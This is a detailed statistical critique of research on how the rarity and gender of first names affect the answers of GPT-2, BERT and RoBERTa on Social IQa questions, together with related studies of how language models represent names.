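If the gap were a by-product of poor performance, it should shrink as a model gets better at the task. Jeoung and colleagues tested this by calculating Spearman correlations between each model's accuracy and the size of the difference between lists at each epoch. A Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings match, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Most of the correlations were not significant. The correlations for agreement across all names were 0.536 for GPT-2, −0.500 for BERT and 0.500 for RoBERTa. The researchers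 infer that fine-tuning has a bottleneck, because accuracy improved while the differences between lists stayed relatively constant.

This test could detect only strong relationships. The p-values match a calculation from eleven points, one for each epoch from 0 to 10, so a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.6 to be significant. BERT's correlation of −0.500 could well reflect a gap that narrowed as accuracy rose, as the agreement table also suggests. The points are also not independent, since each epoch continues from the one before.

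Three of the 18 frequency correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The three also differ in sign. As accuracy rose, GPT-2's accuracy difference for female names tended to rise (0.618), while BERT's differences for male names tended to fall in both accuracy (−0.609) and agreement (−0.645). One of the other values is probably a misprint, because BERT's −0.500 has a p-value of 0.117 and RoBERTa's 0.500 has a p-value of 0.17, but correlations of equal strength from the same number of points should have the same p-value.

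### BERT before fine-tuning

The largest number in either table for all names is BERT's accuracy difference of 0.258 at epoch 0. At that point the model had apparently not learned to answer the questions at all, so the difference may not reflect a strong name bias that fine-tuning later removed.

The researchers describe no training of the added output layer before epoch 0, and programs normally fill a new layer with small random numbers. For candidate answer i, the layer computes the score

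lᵢ = w·hᵢ + b

where hᵢ is the model's summary of the question with that answer, w is the layer's list of weights and b is a constant. The constant is the same for all three candidates, so it cannot affect the choice. If w is random, the choice depends on a random combination of the numbers in hᵢ. The opposite weights, −w, are usually just as likely to come up, and with them the model would choose the answer that it had ranked last.

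A model like this should be right about a third of the time, on average over many random layers. If BERT's error rate averaged two-thirds across the two lists, a relative difference of 0.258 under the printed formula would mean that it erred on 74 percent of questions about people with common names, such as James, and 59 percent of questions about people with rare names, such as Andrine.

The direction of the effect depends on how the researchers computed the score. Their formula gives 1 to a wrong answer, but if their code gives 1 to a correct answer instead, BERT was right about 37 percent of the time for common names and 30 percent for rare ones. The paper does not discuss the direction, but their released code should show which scoring they used. The direction hardly matters for the fine-tuned models because the differences are close to zero.

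The value 0.258 describes BERT together with one random layer, whichever direction the difference takes. The tiny p-value means the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference, but another random layer could have produced a smaller or opposite one. Measuring a tendency of BERT itself would require averaging results over many random layers. A single test can at most suggest that BERT's summaries differ between common and rare names in a way that affects the comparison of answers.

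Agreement before fine-tuning is somewhat easier to interpret because it does not depend on which answer is correct. If a model's summaries vary more among rare names than among common ones, many different random layers would produce less agreement for rare names. The early gaps in BERT and RoBERTa may therefore reflect a real difference in how the models represent the two lists. They do not show that the models reasoned differently about people with rare names, since neither model had learned the task.

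Jeoung and colleagues included epoch 0 because earlier research mostly studied models without fine-tuning. But that research tested abilities the models already had, such as predicting the word after a name, whereas at epoch 0 the model chooses an answer through a new random layer. The fall from 0.258 to 0.007 is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning makes a model fairer.

### Twelve tests of agreement

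The case for a frequency effect depends on agreement after fine-tuning, for which Jeoung and colleagues ran twelve tests. For each of the three models, they made the three comparisons in the table and also compared male with female names, which never showed a significant difference. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent.

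The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042. Only BERT's comparisons of all names (0.022) and of male names (0.027) pass. The results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.036, do not.

The Bonferroni correction is strict, especially when tests overlap as these do. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, rather than the chance of having any. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/12, the next with 0.05 × 2/12, and so on. The fourth smallest here is 0.02, above its threshold of 0.0167, and all the larger p-values are also above their thresholds. The same two BERT results remain significant.

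A reader who cares only about the overall effect of frequency could reasonably count just the three tests of all names instead of all twelve. Holm's method (a refinement of Bonferroni) then compares the smallest p-value with 0.0167, the next with 0.025 and the largest with 0.05, and all three fall below their thresholds.

But pronouns can affect the all-names comparison if the two lists contain different shares of women's names. The six male-only and female-only comparisons avoid this problem, and among them only BERT's result for male names is significant at a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083.

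Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. If there were no real effect, about one of the twelve p-values should be below 0.05, but six are. The gap also has the same direction in all three models and for both sexes, which is some evidence of a real difference between the lists. It is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would provide, because every model received the same names and questions. If the LEAST list contains a few peculiar names, they could lower agreement in all three models.

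In BERT, the difference is significant for men's names (0.027) and not for women's (0.016), but the estimate for women is less precise. The p-values imply that the two estimates differ by less than the margin of error on their difference, so these results don't establish that rarity matters for men's names and not for women's.

### How much the accuracy results rule out

After fine-tuning, the models' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two lists (p = 0.841). The data fit well with no difference, but they may fit equally well with a difference large enough to matter, so this result does not show that the models are equally accurate on both lists.

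The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large the effect of name frequency could be. In a t-test with many observations, a p-value of 0.841 corresponds to an estimate about 0.2 standard errors from zero. BERT's accuracy difference was 0.007, so its standard error was about 0.035 and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.075. BERT's error rate could therefore be about 6 percentage points lower on common names than on rare ones, or about 7 points higher. For RoBERTa, the interval is about −0.05 to 0.06, and for GPT-2 it is about as wide as BERT's.

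These are relative differences. The larger version of BERT that Sap and colleagues tested got 35.5 percent of the questions wrong. At that error rate, 7 percent more errors would be about 2.5 percentage points, or 25 extra wrong answers per thousand questions. That is small but not negligible, and about as large as the whole agreement gap per thousand.

The same calculation for agreement gives GPT-2 a standard error of about 0.006, roughly a sixth of its standard error for accuracy. The study could therefore detect much smaller differences in agreement than in accuracy. If BERT's relative difference in errors had been 0.022, the same as its difference in agreement, its p-value would have been about 0.5. Even if rarity affected both by the same percentage, one would expect the study to detect an effect only on agreement.

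To show that accuracy is practically equal, researchers would have to decide how large a difference they can ignore, such as 2 percent, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. None of the three intervals does. One p-value in the accuracy table also looks wrong. GPT-2's difference for female names is 0.008 with a p-value of 0.990, which would make its standard error almost twenty times as large as the others.

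### Names, questions and training runs as samples

A t-test on agreement treats questions as the sample, because each list of names has one agreement score per question. A small p-value suggests that the gap would appear again with new questions of the same kind and the same 200 names on each list. It does not show whether the gap would appear with 200 other rare names.

A few names can produce the whole gap. If one rare name got a different answer from the other 199 on every question, it would account for most of the gap in GPT-2 or RoBERTa, and two such names would account for BERT's. No name is likely to differ every time, but ten names that each differed on a tenth of the questions would have about the same effect. The p-value could therefore be very small even if 190 of the 200 rare names behaved just like common ones.

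The records contain many candidates. nancy.cc lists Profit (five boys in 1889) and Oklahoma (five girls in 1907), which are as rare as Andrine. It also lists Bengiman (five boys in 1888), apparently a misspelling of Benjamin, and Trudy as a name for five boys in 1946. If the researchers counted each sex separately, their list of rare male names could include even a familiar woman's name like Trudy. "Profit went to the doctor for a routine checkup" hardly reads like a sentence about a person, so a model may answer it differently for reasons other than the name's rarity.

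This is easy to test because so many names are tied at the bottom of the records. Researchers could draw more than a hundred separate lists of 200 names from the roughly 25,000 entries with fewer than ten births and measure how much the agreement score varies between them. If nearly all the lists had lower agreement than the common names, the result would apply to very rare names in general.

Fine-tuning adds another source of chance, because the resulting model depends on the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training questions. Jeoung and colleagues report one result per model and no variation between runs, so they appear to have fine-tuned each model once. If BERT were retrained, different questions might be near ties, and a gap of 1 or 2 percent could grow, shrink or disappear. The agreement between three models with different pretraining is somewhat reassuring,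 but fine-tuning each model several times would be a more direct check.

The researchers acknowledge that their results might change with a cut-off other than 200. Extending the common list would add somewhat less common names, such as those ranked 300th or 400th, and so change the kind of name being sampled. Extending the rare list would mostly add more names with five births, which would give a better sample of the same kind of name.

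### Other differences between common and rare names

Jeoung and colleagues compared whole lists of names that differed in more than frequency, so even a gap that held for every list of very rare names might not be caused by frequency.

Mary and Windfield differ in several ways that a model could pick up. Windfield is longer, and GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into the ordinary words "wind" and "field". Nearly all the names in the Social IQa training questions are common, so fine-tuning also gives the models practice with Mary and hardly any with Windfield. Andrine is used in Norway, Sweden and Denmark, according to Nordic Names' *Andrine*, so it may look like an ordinary name to readers from those countries.

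Names can also suggest age. Johfre (2020) tested how people perceive 228 American names and found that most of them strongly signal age, which can distort experiments that use names to signal something else. Three of the rare names in the paper's examples appear in birth records only in 1891 or 1917, so a model might associate them with older people or older texts. But birth records don't reliably predict such associations. In Johfre's study, the age people associated with a name often didn't match the average birth year of those who had it well.

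Variety within the lists is a particular problem for the agreement score, which measures how differently a model treats the names on one list. The most common names are mostly familiar English first names, while the rarest include surnames, place names, misspellings and names from many languages. Answers could vary more across the rare list simply because its names have less in common. 200 equally rare names that all looked like Andrine might show as much agreement as the common list, and a mixed list of better-known words might show as little as the rare one.

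The School of Information Sciences describes the finding as an effect of the frequency of first names "in a model", but the researchers measured frequency by counting births and did not check how often the names occur in training text.

Testing names at several levels of frequency would give stronger evidence than comparing only the two extremes. If agreement fell at each step from very common names to very rare ones, any other explanation would need a property that changes in the same steps. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) uses this design for ordinary words, with frequencies from an outside collection of text. In every pretrained model it covers, grammatical sentences became steadily less probable as their words became rarer, and the average log probability per word dropped by 2.58 points from the most frequent level to the least frequent. Word counts from outside a model's training text can therefore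 capture something about how familiar a word is to the model. But a less probable sentence need not lead to a different answer, so the result does not show that rare names change what a model predicts about a person.

Testing several frequency levels would also include far more people. If every name on the LEAST list has five recorded births, the list represents about 1,000 people, out of NameAlmanac's total of more than 375 million. According to the Social Security Administration's *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*, the thousand most popular names covered about 72 percent of American births in 2025. More than a quarter of babies therefore received a less popular name, but most of those names are still far more common than Andrine or Windfield, and the experiment has no results for them.

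## The gender of names and the indirect effect through pronouns

Jeoung and colleagues also compared men's names with women's names and found no significant difference on either score in any of the three models, before or after fine-tuning. The table gives the relative differences, with p-values in brackets. A positive number means more errors on men's names in the first row and more agreement across men's names in the second.

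| MALE → FEMALE | GPT-2 before | BERT before | RoBERTa before | GPT-2 after | BERT after | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.001 (0.801) | 0.005 (0.634) | −0.025 (0.627) | 0.002 (0.819) | −0.002 (0.965) | 0.002 (0.751) |
| Agreement score | 0.02 (0.712) | 0.009 (0.306) | 0.010 (0.267) | 0.004 (0.565) | −0.002 (0.722) | 0.007 (0.354) |

After fine-tuning, BERT's 95 percent confidence interval for the gender gap in agreement, calculated from the p-value, is about −0.013 to 0.009. This excludes a gender gap as large as BERT's frequency gap of 0.022. The intervals for GPT-2 (−0.010 to 0.018) and RoBERTa (−0.008 to 0.022), calculated the same way, do not rule out gender gaps as large as those models' frequency gaps, which were 0.013 and 0.012 respectively.

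The accuracy results are harder to use. BERT's interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.09, so it could make 9 percent more errors on either list. RoBERTa's p-values, 0.627 and 0.751, are identical to those printed for the comparison of common and rare male names, where the differences were −0.018 and 0.011. Two separate comparisons are unlikely to produce the same pair of p-values, so one pair is probably a copying error.

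The male and female lists may also overlap. If the records contain both boys and girls called Lee, Jeoung and colleagues count Lee as a name of both genders. A literal reading of this rule would also make Trudy a male name, because of the five boys who received it in 1946. Names on both lists make the lists more alike, which pulls the measured difference toward zero.

### Different answers with equal scores

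As with common and rare names, equal scores do not mean that a model gives men and women the same answers. If a model predicted in the checkup question that every man will finish his projects and every woman will call the doctor, the measured effect of gender would be zero. Yet those answers follow the stereotype that men ignore medical advice.

The same thing can happen when the model is often right:

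| | Time off (correct) | Finish projects | Call the doctor | Error rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 men's names | 120 | 70 | 10 | 40% | 0.48 |
| 200 women's names | 120 | 10 | 70 | 40% | 0.48 |

Agreement looks only at pairs of names from the same list. A simple remedy is to draw one name from each list and ask how often the two get the same answer. If pⱼ is the share of men's names that get answer j, and qⱼ is the share of women's names, that probability is Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ. In the table it is about 0.40, which is lower than the agreement within either list. For large lists, the gap between the average agreement within lists and the agreement across them is

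½ Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²

This is zero only if men's and women's names get each answer equally often. Jeoung and colleagues do not report it, but anyone with the models' answers could calculate it.

The accuracy comparison has a further weakness, because it adds up differences over all the questions. If a model makes more mistakes about men in questions about childcare and more about women in questions about sport, the differences can cancel out in the total. The null result is some evidence against a large general tendency to do worse on one gender, but not against stereotypes that affect different questions in opposite directions. Other measures do find gender differences on this kind of task.

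### Names and pronouns that changed together

Jeoung and colleagues list the comparison of men's and women's names under direct effects, but the intervention they define replaces the name and its pronouns together. Measuring a direct effect would require keeping the pronouns fixed, which would produce sentences in which Alice finishes "his" projects, and they don't describe any such sentences. The figures in the first table are therefore probably total effects. Checking the released code could confirm this.

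A total effect near zero could result from two effects that cancel. If changing James to Alice raised the error rate by two percentage points and changing "he" to "she" lowered it by two, the comparison would show no difference. The null result is still useful for judging whether a model makes more mistakes about women, since ordinary text about a woman usually contains both a woman's name and "she", but it does not isolate the effect of the name.

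### Changing only the pronoun

Jeoung and colleagues measured the indirect effect by keeping each name and changing only its pronouns. They reported the result for four lists of names.

| Indirect effect | GPT-2 before | BERT before | RoBERTa before | GPT-2 after | BERT after | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common names | 0.055 | 0.107 | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.037 |
| Rare names | 0.043 | 0.091 | 0.171 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
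| Women's names | 0.072 | 0.145 | 0.185 | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.051 |
| Men's names | 0.030 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

These numbers come without p-values, so we cannot tell which of them could be due to chance. The researchers do not state which score they averaged or which pronoun they subtracted from which. All 24 values are positive. This may be because changing the pronoun always moved the score in the same direction, or because the researchers took absolute values, in which case even random changes would produce positive numbers instead of canceling out.

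Jeoung and colleagues describe the indirect effect as marginally smaller after fine-tuning. That fits GPT-2, where it fell slightly for common names and men's names and rose for the other two lists (from 0.072 to 0.079 for women's names). The effect fell much more in RoBERTa, by 47 to 82 percent depending on the list, and in BERT, by 56 to 58 percent on every list (from 0.145 to 0.063 for women's names). BERT's drop is so uniform that it looks more like a change in the overall scale of the scores than in how BERT handles particular names. The values from before fine-tuning are also a poor baseline because they depend on an output layer that had not yet learned the task.

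Changing the pronoun had a larger effect for women's names than for men's in every model. This is the most regular pattern in the table, but the researchers do not discuss it. After fine-tuning, the effect was about 3.0 times as large for women's names in GPT-2, 2.5 times in BERT and 2.8 times in RoBERTa. If this pattern is real, the effect of a pronoun depends on the name it refers to, and the direct and indirect effects of gender would not add up to the total effect.

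A name's rarity made little difference by comparison. After fine-tuning, the indirect effect was almost the same for rare and common names in GPT-2, and slightly smaller for rare names in BERT and RoBERTa, although one might expect a model to rely more on the pronoun when the name is unfamiliar.

The researchers do not explain how they built the male and female lists. They may have divided the same 400 names first by frequency and then by gender, which would explain why the two comparisons have nearly the same average in each model. In GPT-2 after fine-tuning, the values for men's and women's names average 0.0525, as do the values for common and rare names. The two averages are 0.044 and 0.043 in BERT, and 0.0345 and 0.034 in RoBERTa. If the researchers did reuse the names, about half of those in the gender comparison were extremely rare ones like Navajo and Windfield. A model may associate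 such names only weakly with either gender, which would make a difference between men's and women's names harder to detect.

### Which cue a model relies on

After fine-tuning, GPT-2 had the largest pronoun effect on all four lists and RoBERTa the smallest. The position of the pronoun may partly explain this. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) studied how BERT and GPT-2 choose between "he" and "she" when a text contains several clues to a person's gender. The models had to predict the last pronoun in Wikipedia biographies, which usually begin with a name and continue with words like "actor" and "he".

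To find out which clue mattered, Amirzadeh and colleagues replaced the model's internal values for one clue at a time with values from a version of the text about someone of the opposite gender. In one example, the actor Ron Masak became the actress Amy Willinsky. They then measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. BERT relied most on the first clue and GPT-2 on the last. A second method, which measured how much each clue contributed to the model's representation of the missing pronoun, gave the same result. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced the opening names with "he" or "she", so it depended on a clue's position rather than on whether the clue was a name.

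In the checkup question, the name comes before the pronoun, so a model that relies on the latest clue should be more sensitive to a change of pronoun, as GPT-2 was. But predicting a pronoun is a different task from choosing an answer about what someone will do next, and Amirzadeh and colleagues included only texts where the model predicted the pronoun correctly. The ranking was also reversed before fine-tuning, when GPT-2 had the smallest effect on every list.

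### Tests that separate names from pronouns

Experiments on newer models have isolated the effect of the pronoun better. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to rate the likeability of people described in short profiles, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first test changed the name and pronouns together. For example, Dominic Reyes became Dominique Reyes, and "he" became "she". The average rating over six profiles was 4.22 for the originals and 4.21 for the swapped versions (p = 0.876).

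The second test kept the name Alex Wilson and changed only the pronouns. The average was 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they" (p = 0.238). The first test measures a total effect and the second measures the effect of the pronoun alone, a separation the name study needed. Neither test changes the name while holding the pronoun fixed, and the second uses only one profile. Mahmud and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that the models have no gender bias.

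In other settings the pronoun can matter more than the name. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found gender gaps in hiring advice from older models. In two of those models, the difference in recommended pay was about twice as large when a neutral name came with a stated pronoun as when the name itself was gendered. However, a label such as "(she/her)" after a name on a résumé is more conspicuous than a "she" in the middle of a story.

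### What counts as a man's or a woman's name

All these comparisons require researchers to classify names as male or female. Birth records give only the proportion of each sex among a name's bearers, so the classification depends on a cut-off. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) classified a name as female or male if at least 85 percent of the babies who received it in a given year were of that sex, and as neutral if each sex made up at least 10 percent. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) classified a name as neutral if neither sex reached 95 percent. A name that is 92 percent female would therefore count as female under the first rule but neutral under the second.

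The share also changes over time. You et al. found that the name Victory was male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016. The name study's list combines 139 years of records, so it can only give such a name an average. The share varies by country too. Gautam et al. note that Nicola and Andrea are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany.

Their main objection is that a name is weak evidence of who someone is. American birth records classify every baby as male or female, so they leave out anyone who is neither, and people can later change their names. In one survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names had chosen a neutral one. Researchers cannot know how often they misclassify people by name without asking them. When other researchers checked tools that infer gender or race from names against the self-reports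 of nearly 20,000 social science authors, overall error rates ranged from 4.6 to 86 percent, depending on the tool.

Ambiguous names cause problems whether researchers keep or exclude them. If a tool rates the name Miaoran as 60 percent female and researchers then count everyone called Miaoran as a woman, they misclassify every man with that name. If they drop the name, they change the population they are studying. Many Chinese names lose their association with a gender when written in the Latin alphabet, so excluding ambiguous names removes some groups more than others.

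This criticism is strongest when researchers use names to classify real people, for instance to count the women who publish in a field. It is weaker against name substitution, because the Alice in the checkup question is fictional and nobody can misidentify her. The method only requires that the model associate the name with women. Gautam and colleagues accept part of this reply. They distinguish a person's identity from how others perceive a name, and grant that some names may be better indicators of perception.

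The reply makes birth records an indirect measure, though. If the question is about the model's associations, researchers have to check that they match the records. A model may have no clear association for a name that five girls received in 1917. In that case, a null result shows only that the experiment did not change the gender the model associated with the name.

### How models encode the gender of a name

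For newer models, the match with birth records is good but imperfect. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, tested four open models with 470 first names, ranging from almost entirely male to almost entirely female. To find a direction inside each model that corresponds to gender, they took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", averaged each word's internal representation over thousands of Wikipedia sentences, and computed the direction along which the pairs differed most. A name's position along that direction, calculated as a dot product, measures how feminine or masculine the model's representation of the name is.

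These positions correlated with the female share in birth records at 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 in Mistral-7B. When the researchers asked the models whether each name was male or female, the answers correlated more strongly with that share, at 0.87 and 0.91. The single direction therefore captures only part of the models' information about a name's gender.

Models can also assign a gender to names that the records don't classify as male or female. You et al. asked GPT-3.5 to classify American names as male, female or neutral. It correctly classified 92 percent of the male names and 97 percent of the female names, but only 16 percent of the neutral names. BERT identified 91 percent of the neutral names after fine-tuning on labelled examples. This shows that BERT can learn the distinction, but not that it made the distinction before fine-tuning.

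The gender that a model associates with a name depends partly on the rest of the text. In experiments by An and colleagues, a name's representation became more feminine when the text described the person as a nurse and more masculine when it described them as a comedian. In most of the models, ambiguous names shifted more than strongly gendered ones. The situation in a Social IQa question could therefore influence whether a model treats Windfield as a man or a woman, particularly if the name is ambiguous.

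An and colleagues then tested whether these associations affect a model's answers. They used 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, all without names or gendered pronouns. They inserted each of the 470 names into every biography and asked the models for the person's occupation. Because the biographies had no gendered pronouns, any difference between names is a direct effect of the name.

More feminine names made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to recognise a dietitian (a correlation of 0.68) and less likely to recognise a pastor (−0.55). One biography described someone who wrote religious books for sports fans. The model correctly called this person a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, but a journalist when it was Alejandra or Khadijah. Averaging over both occupations would hide much of this effect, just as averaging over Social IQa questions could hide opposite errors about men and women.

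The internal measurements only partly explain these errors. Across occupations, the link between a name's position on the gender direction and the model's predictions matched the observed bias fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. Nurses were a clear exception in Llama, which recognised them much more often when they had feminine names (0.66) even though the internal link was weak (0.12). Accountants were another, with a strong internal link (−0.42) but only a slight bias in the answers (−0.10).

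A model can also encode a name's gender without any visible effect on what it writes. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and added an instruction to sign off with one of the ten most common male or ten most common female names. The name's gender had no significant effect on the length, complexity or style of the responses, but a simple classifier could identify it from the internal values of Llama-3.2-3B 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They conclude that the model encodes the name's gender but does not use it in writing. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the responses they analysed apparently came from GPT-4 and the internal values from Llama.

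## Names in training text and inside the models

A model may answer less consistently about people with rare names because those names seldom appeared in its training text. Jeoung and colleagues measured name frequency by counting births, so they could not test this explanation directly. Wolfe and Caliskan counted names in training text and compared the counts with how four pretrained models (BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet) split each name into tokens and represent it. They did not study RoBERTa.

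### Name counts by gender and race

The researchers started from a list of first names in American mortgage data, where applicants had stated their race or ethnicity, and kept the 3,757 that also appear in the 1990 birth records. They labelled each name with the most common gender and racial group among its bearers. Andrine, Navajo and Windfield cannot be among the 3,757, because the birth records contain them only in 1891 or 1917. Few if any of the 3,757 names are as rare as those on the LEAST list.

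The table shows how often the median name in each group occurs in two of the reconstructed text collections, and what share of the names each tokenizer keeps whole.

| Group | Names | Median count, Wikipedia | Median count, GPT-2's web pages | Single-token, BERT | Single-token, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,216 | 28,455 | 13,593 | 61.9% | 53.5% |
| Black men | 32 | 21,857 | 12,138 | 56.3% | 43.8% |
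| Asian men | 263 | 10,102 | 4,172 | 33.1% | 37.6% |
| Hispanic men | 243 | 8,384 | 2,215 | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| White women | 1,621 | 5,968 | 2,142 | 30.8% | 21.1% |
| Asian women | 156 | 5,660 | 1,458 | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Hispanic women | 189 | 3,372 | 679 | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| Black women | 37 | 1,566 | 1,034 | 8.1% | 54.1% |

In Wikipedia, the median White man's name occurs about 18 times as often as the median Black woman's name. In both collections, every group of men's names has a higher median than every group of women's names. In Wolfe and Caliskan's figures for C4, the web text used to train T5, White women's names have a higher median (41,710) than Hispanic men's (30,760), although the researchers say the same pattern holds there. The counts may include words that are not first names, since they do not describe any step to distinguish people named Jordan from the country.

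BERT's tokenizer keeps 3 of the 37 Black women's names whole, or 8.1 percent. The 54.1 percent reported for GPT-2 looks like a misprint, because it contradicts the researchers' statement that White men's names are the most often whole in every model. The correct figure may be 5.4 percent, or 2 names out of 37. As a decimal that is 0.0541, which becomes 0.541 if the zero after the decimal point is lost, whereas 20 names out of 37 would be 0.5405.

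Across all the names, the Spearman correlation between a name's frequency in training text and whether it is a single token is 0.835 for BERT, 0.772 for GPT-2, 0.792 for XLNet and 0.630 for T5. Almost any comparison of common and rare names therefore also compares single-token names with names split into several tokens.

### Pleasantness and gender stereotypes

To find out whether rare names have worse associations, the researchers put each name into the sentence "This person's name is ___" and words such as "pleasant" into "This is ___". They then compared the model's internal representations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A name's score is

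s = ( average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words ) / standard deviation of all these cosines

A similar score compares career words with family words, and two more compare mathematics with art and science with art. The scores for each model come from the layer that best reproduced human ratings of how pleasant ordinary words are (layer 9 in BERT and layer 7 in GPT-2).

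The next table gives the correlation between these scores and name frequency. The pleasantness rows cover names of non-White groups, and the others cover women's names.

| Association | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, 25-word lists | 0.492 | −0.011 | 0.020 | −0.139 |
| Pleasant, 8-word lists | −0.021 | −0.022 | 0.229 | 0.020 |
| Career over family | −0.553 | 0.065 | 0.063 | −0.333 |
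| Mathematics over art | −0.311 | 0.139 | 0.094 | −0.199 |
| Science over art | −0.304 | 0.244 | −0.080 | 0.164 |

BERT's correlation of 0.492 means that rarer minority names are closer to unpleasant words. But the correlation disappears with the shorter word lists, so it depends on which words are used to measure pleasantness. There is also some doubt about which names it covers. The list has 920 non-White names, for which a correlation of 0.492 would have a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁷. The researchers report 10⁻¹⁶⁷, which would require far more names.

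Rarity alone can also produce such a result. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) applied a similar test to word2vec embeddings trained on 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding. In areas where the test found more bias against Black names, residents also showed more implicit racial bias (a correlation of 0.23). The correlation fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how rare Black names were in the local tweets. Word2vec had placed rare words near negative ones, so the test was partly measuring rarity. BERT works differently, but its 0.492 could also reflect a mixture of bias and rarity.

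The career result has the opposite implication for rare names, because the correlation of −0.553 means that more common women's names are more strongly tied to family. Wolfe and Caliskan take this to mean that more frequent mentions of a woman's name reinforce the stereotype. More mentions would not make a model fairer if they followed stereotypes.

In the other three models, 12 of the 15 correlations are between −0.2 and 0.2. GPT-2 has almost no correlation between name frequency and pleasantness, yet after fine-tuning its answers agree less across rare names than across common ones. Unpleasant associations are therefore a poor explanation for this gap.

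### The same name in many sentences

Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how much the surrounding words change a name's representation. They collected 1,000 Reddit passages containing the name Taylor, excluding those about public figures such as Taylor Swift. They then replaced Taylor with each name on their list, so "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". This gave each name 1,000 representations per layer from the same passages.

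Self-similarity is the average cosine between two of these representations:

s(w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) / (n² − n)

Here wᵢ is the representation of name w in passage i, and n is 1,000. A score near 1 means the name has almost the same representation in every passage, while a lower score means the representation varies more between passages.

Rarer names had higher self-similarity in every layer examined, with correlations between name frequency and self-similarity ranging from −0.523 to −0.763. Names that the tokenizer split also had higher self-similarity than names it kept whole, averaging 0.840 versus 0.772 in layer 9 of BERT and 0.974 versus 0.810 in GPT-2's last layer.

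Other words show the same pattern. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) measured the spread of BERT's representations of 39,621 words, using ten sentences for each word. The spread grew with the word's frequency in the training text (a correlation of 0.62). Frequency still had an effect after the researchers controlled for the number of meanings a word has, which tends to be higher for common words. The small spread of a rare name's representations is therefore at least partly an ordinary property of rare words. Wolfe and Caliskan allow for this possibility, though they stress that the burden falls on groups whose names are rare in the text.

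### Distance from the starting embedding

High self-similarity could mean that the layers hardly process a rare name, or that they process it heavily but in the same way every time. To decide between these, the researchers compared each layer's representations with the embeddings at the start, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). This measure compares two tables of representations of the same items:

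CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

X and Y usually have one row per item, the superscript T swaps rows and columns, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the similarities between items are the same in X and Y, apart from overall scale, and 0 if X and Y are unrelated.

The correlations with name frequency for the two models that also appear in the name study were:

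| Layer | Self-similarity, BERT | Self-similarity, GPT-2 | CKA with start, BERT | CKA with start, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.688 | −0.703 | 0.461 | −0.299 |
| Second | −0.683 | −0.681 | 0.592 | 0.487 |
| BERT 9, GPT-2 7 | −0.693 | −0.633 | 0.702 | 0.465 |
| Last | −0.598 | −0.640 | 0.480 | 0.242 |

Rarer names end up less similar to their starting embeddings, except in GPT-2's first layer. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the models overfit rare names. In their account, the model has seen a rare name in only a few contexts, and its layers push the name toward a representation that suited those contexts, regardless of the new one. They would have called it underfitting if the layers had left the name close to its starting embedding.

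Tokenization is a simpler explanation for both patterns. GPT-2 builds Windfield from the embeddings for "wind" and "field", which have little to do with a person, so its layers must change them a great deal. "Field" also follows "wind" every time the name appears, so part of what shapes its representation is the same in every sentence, which would raise self-similarity without any overfitting. Calculating the correlation only among single-token names would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers do not report this. They also did not test for overfitting in the usual sense, where a model does better on its training examples than on new ones.

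The CKA figures also raise a technical problem, because a name's entry in the embedding table is identical in all 1,000 passages. A table of starting embeddings with one row per passage therefore has 1,000 identical rows. In the formula above, that row cancels out, and the score depends only on the later layer. Centering (subtracting the average from each column) turns the rows into zeros, and the formula then divides zero by zero. The researchers must have calculated something a little different. They may have included the position information that BERT and GPT-2 add to each embedding. The score would then partly reflect where the name stands in the sentence.

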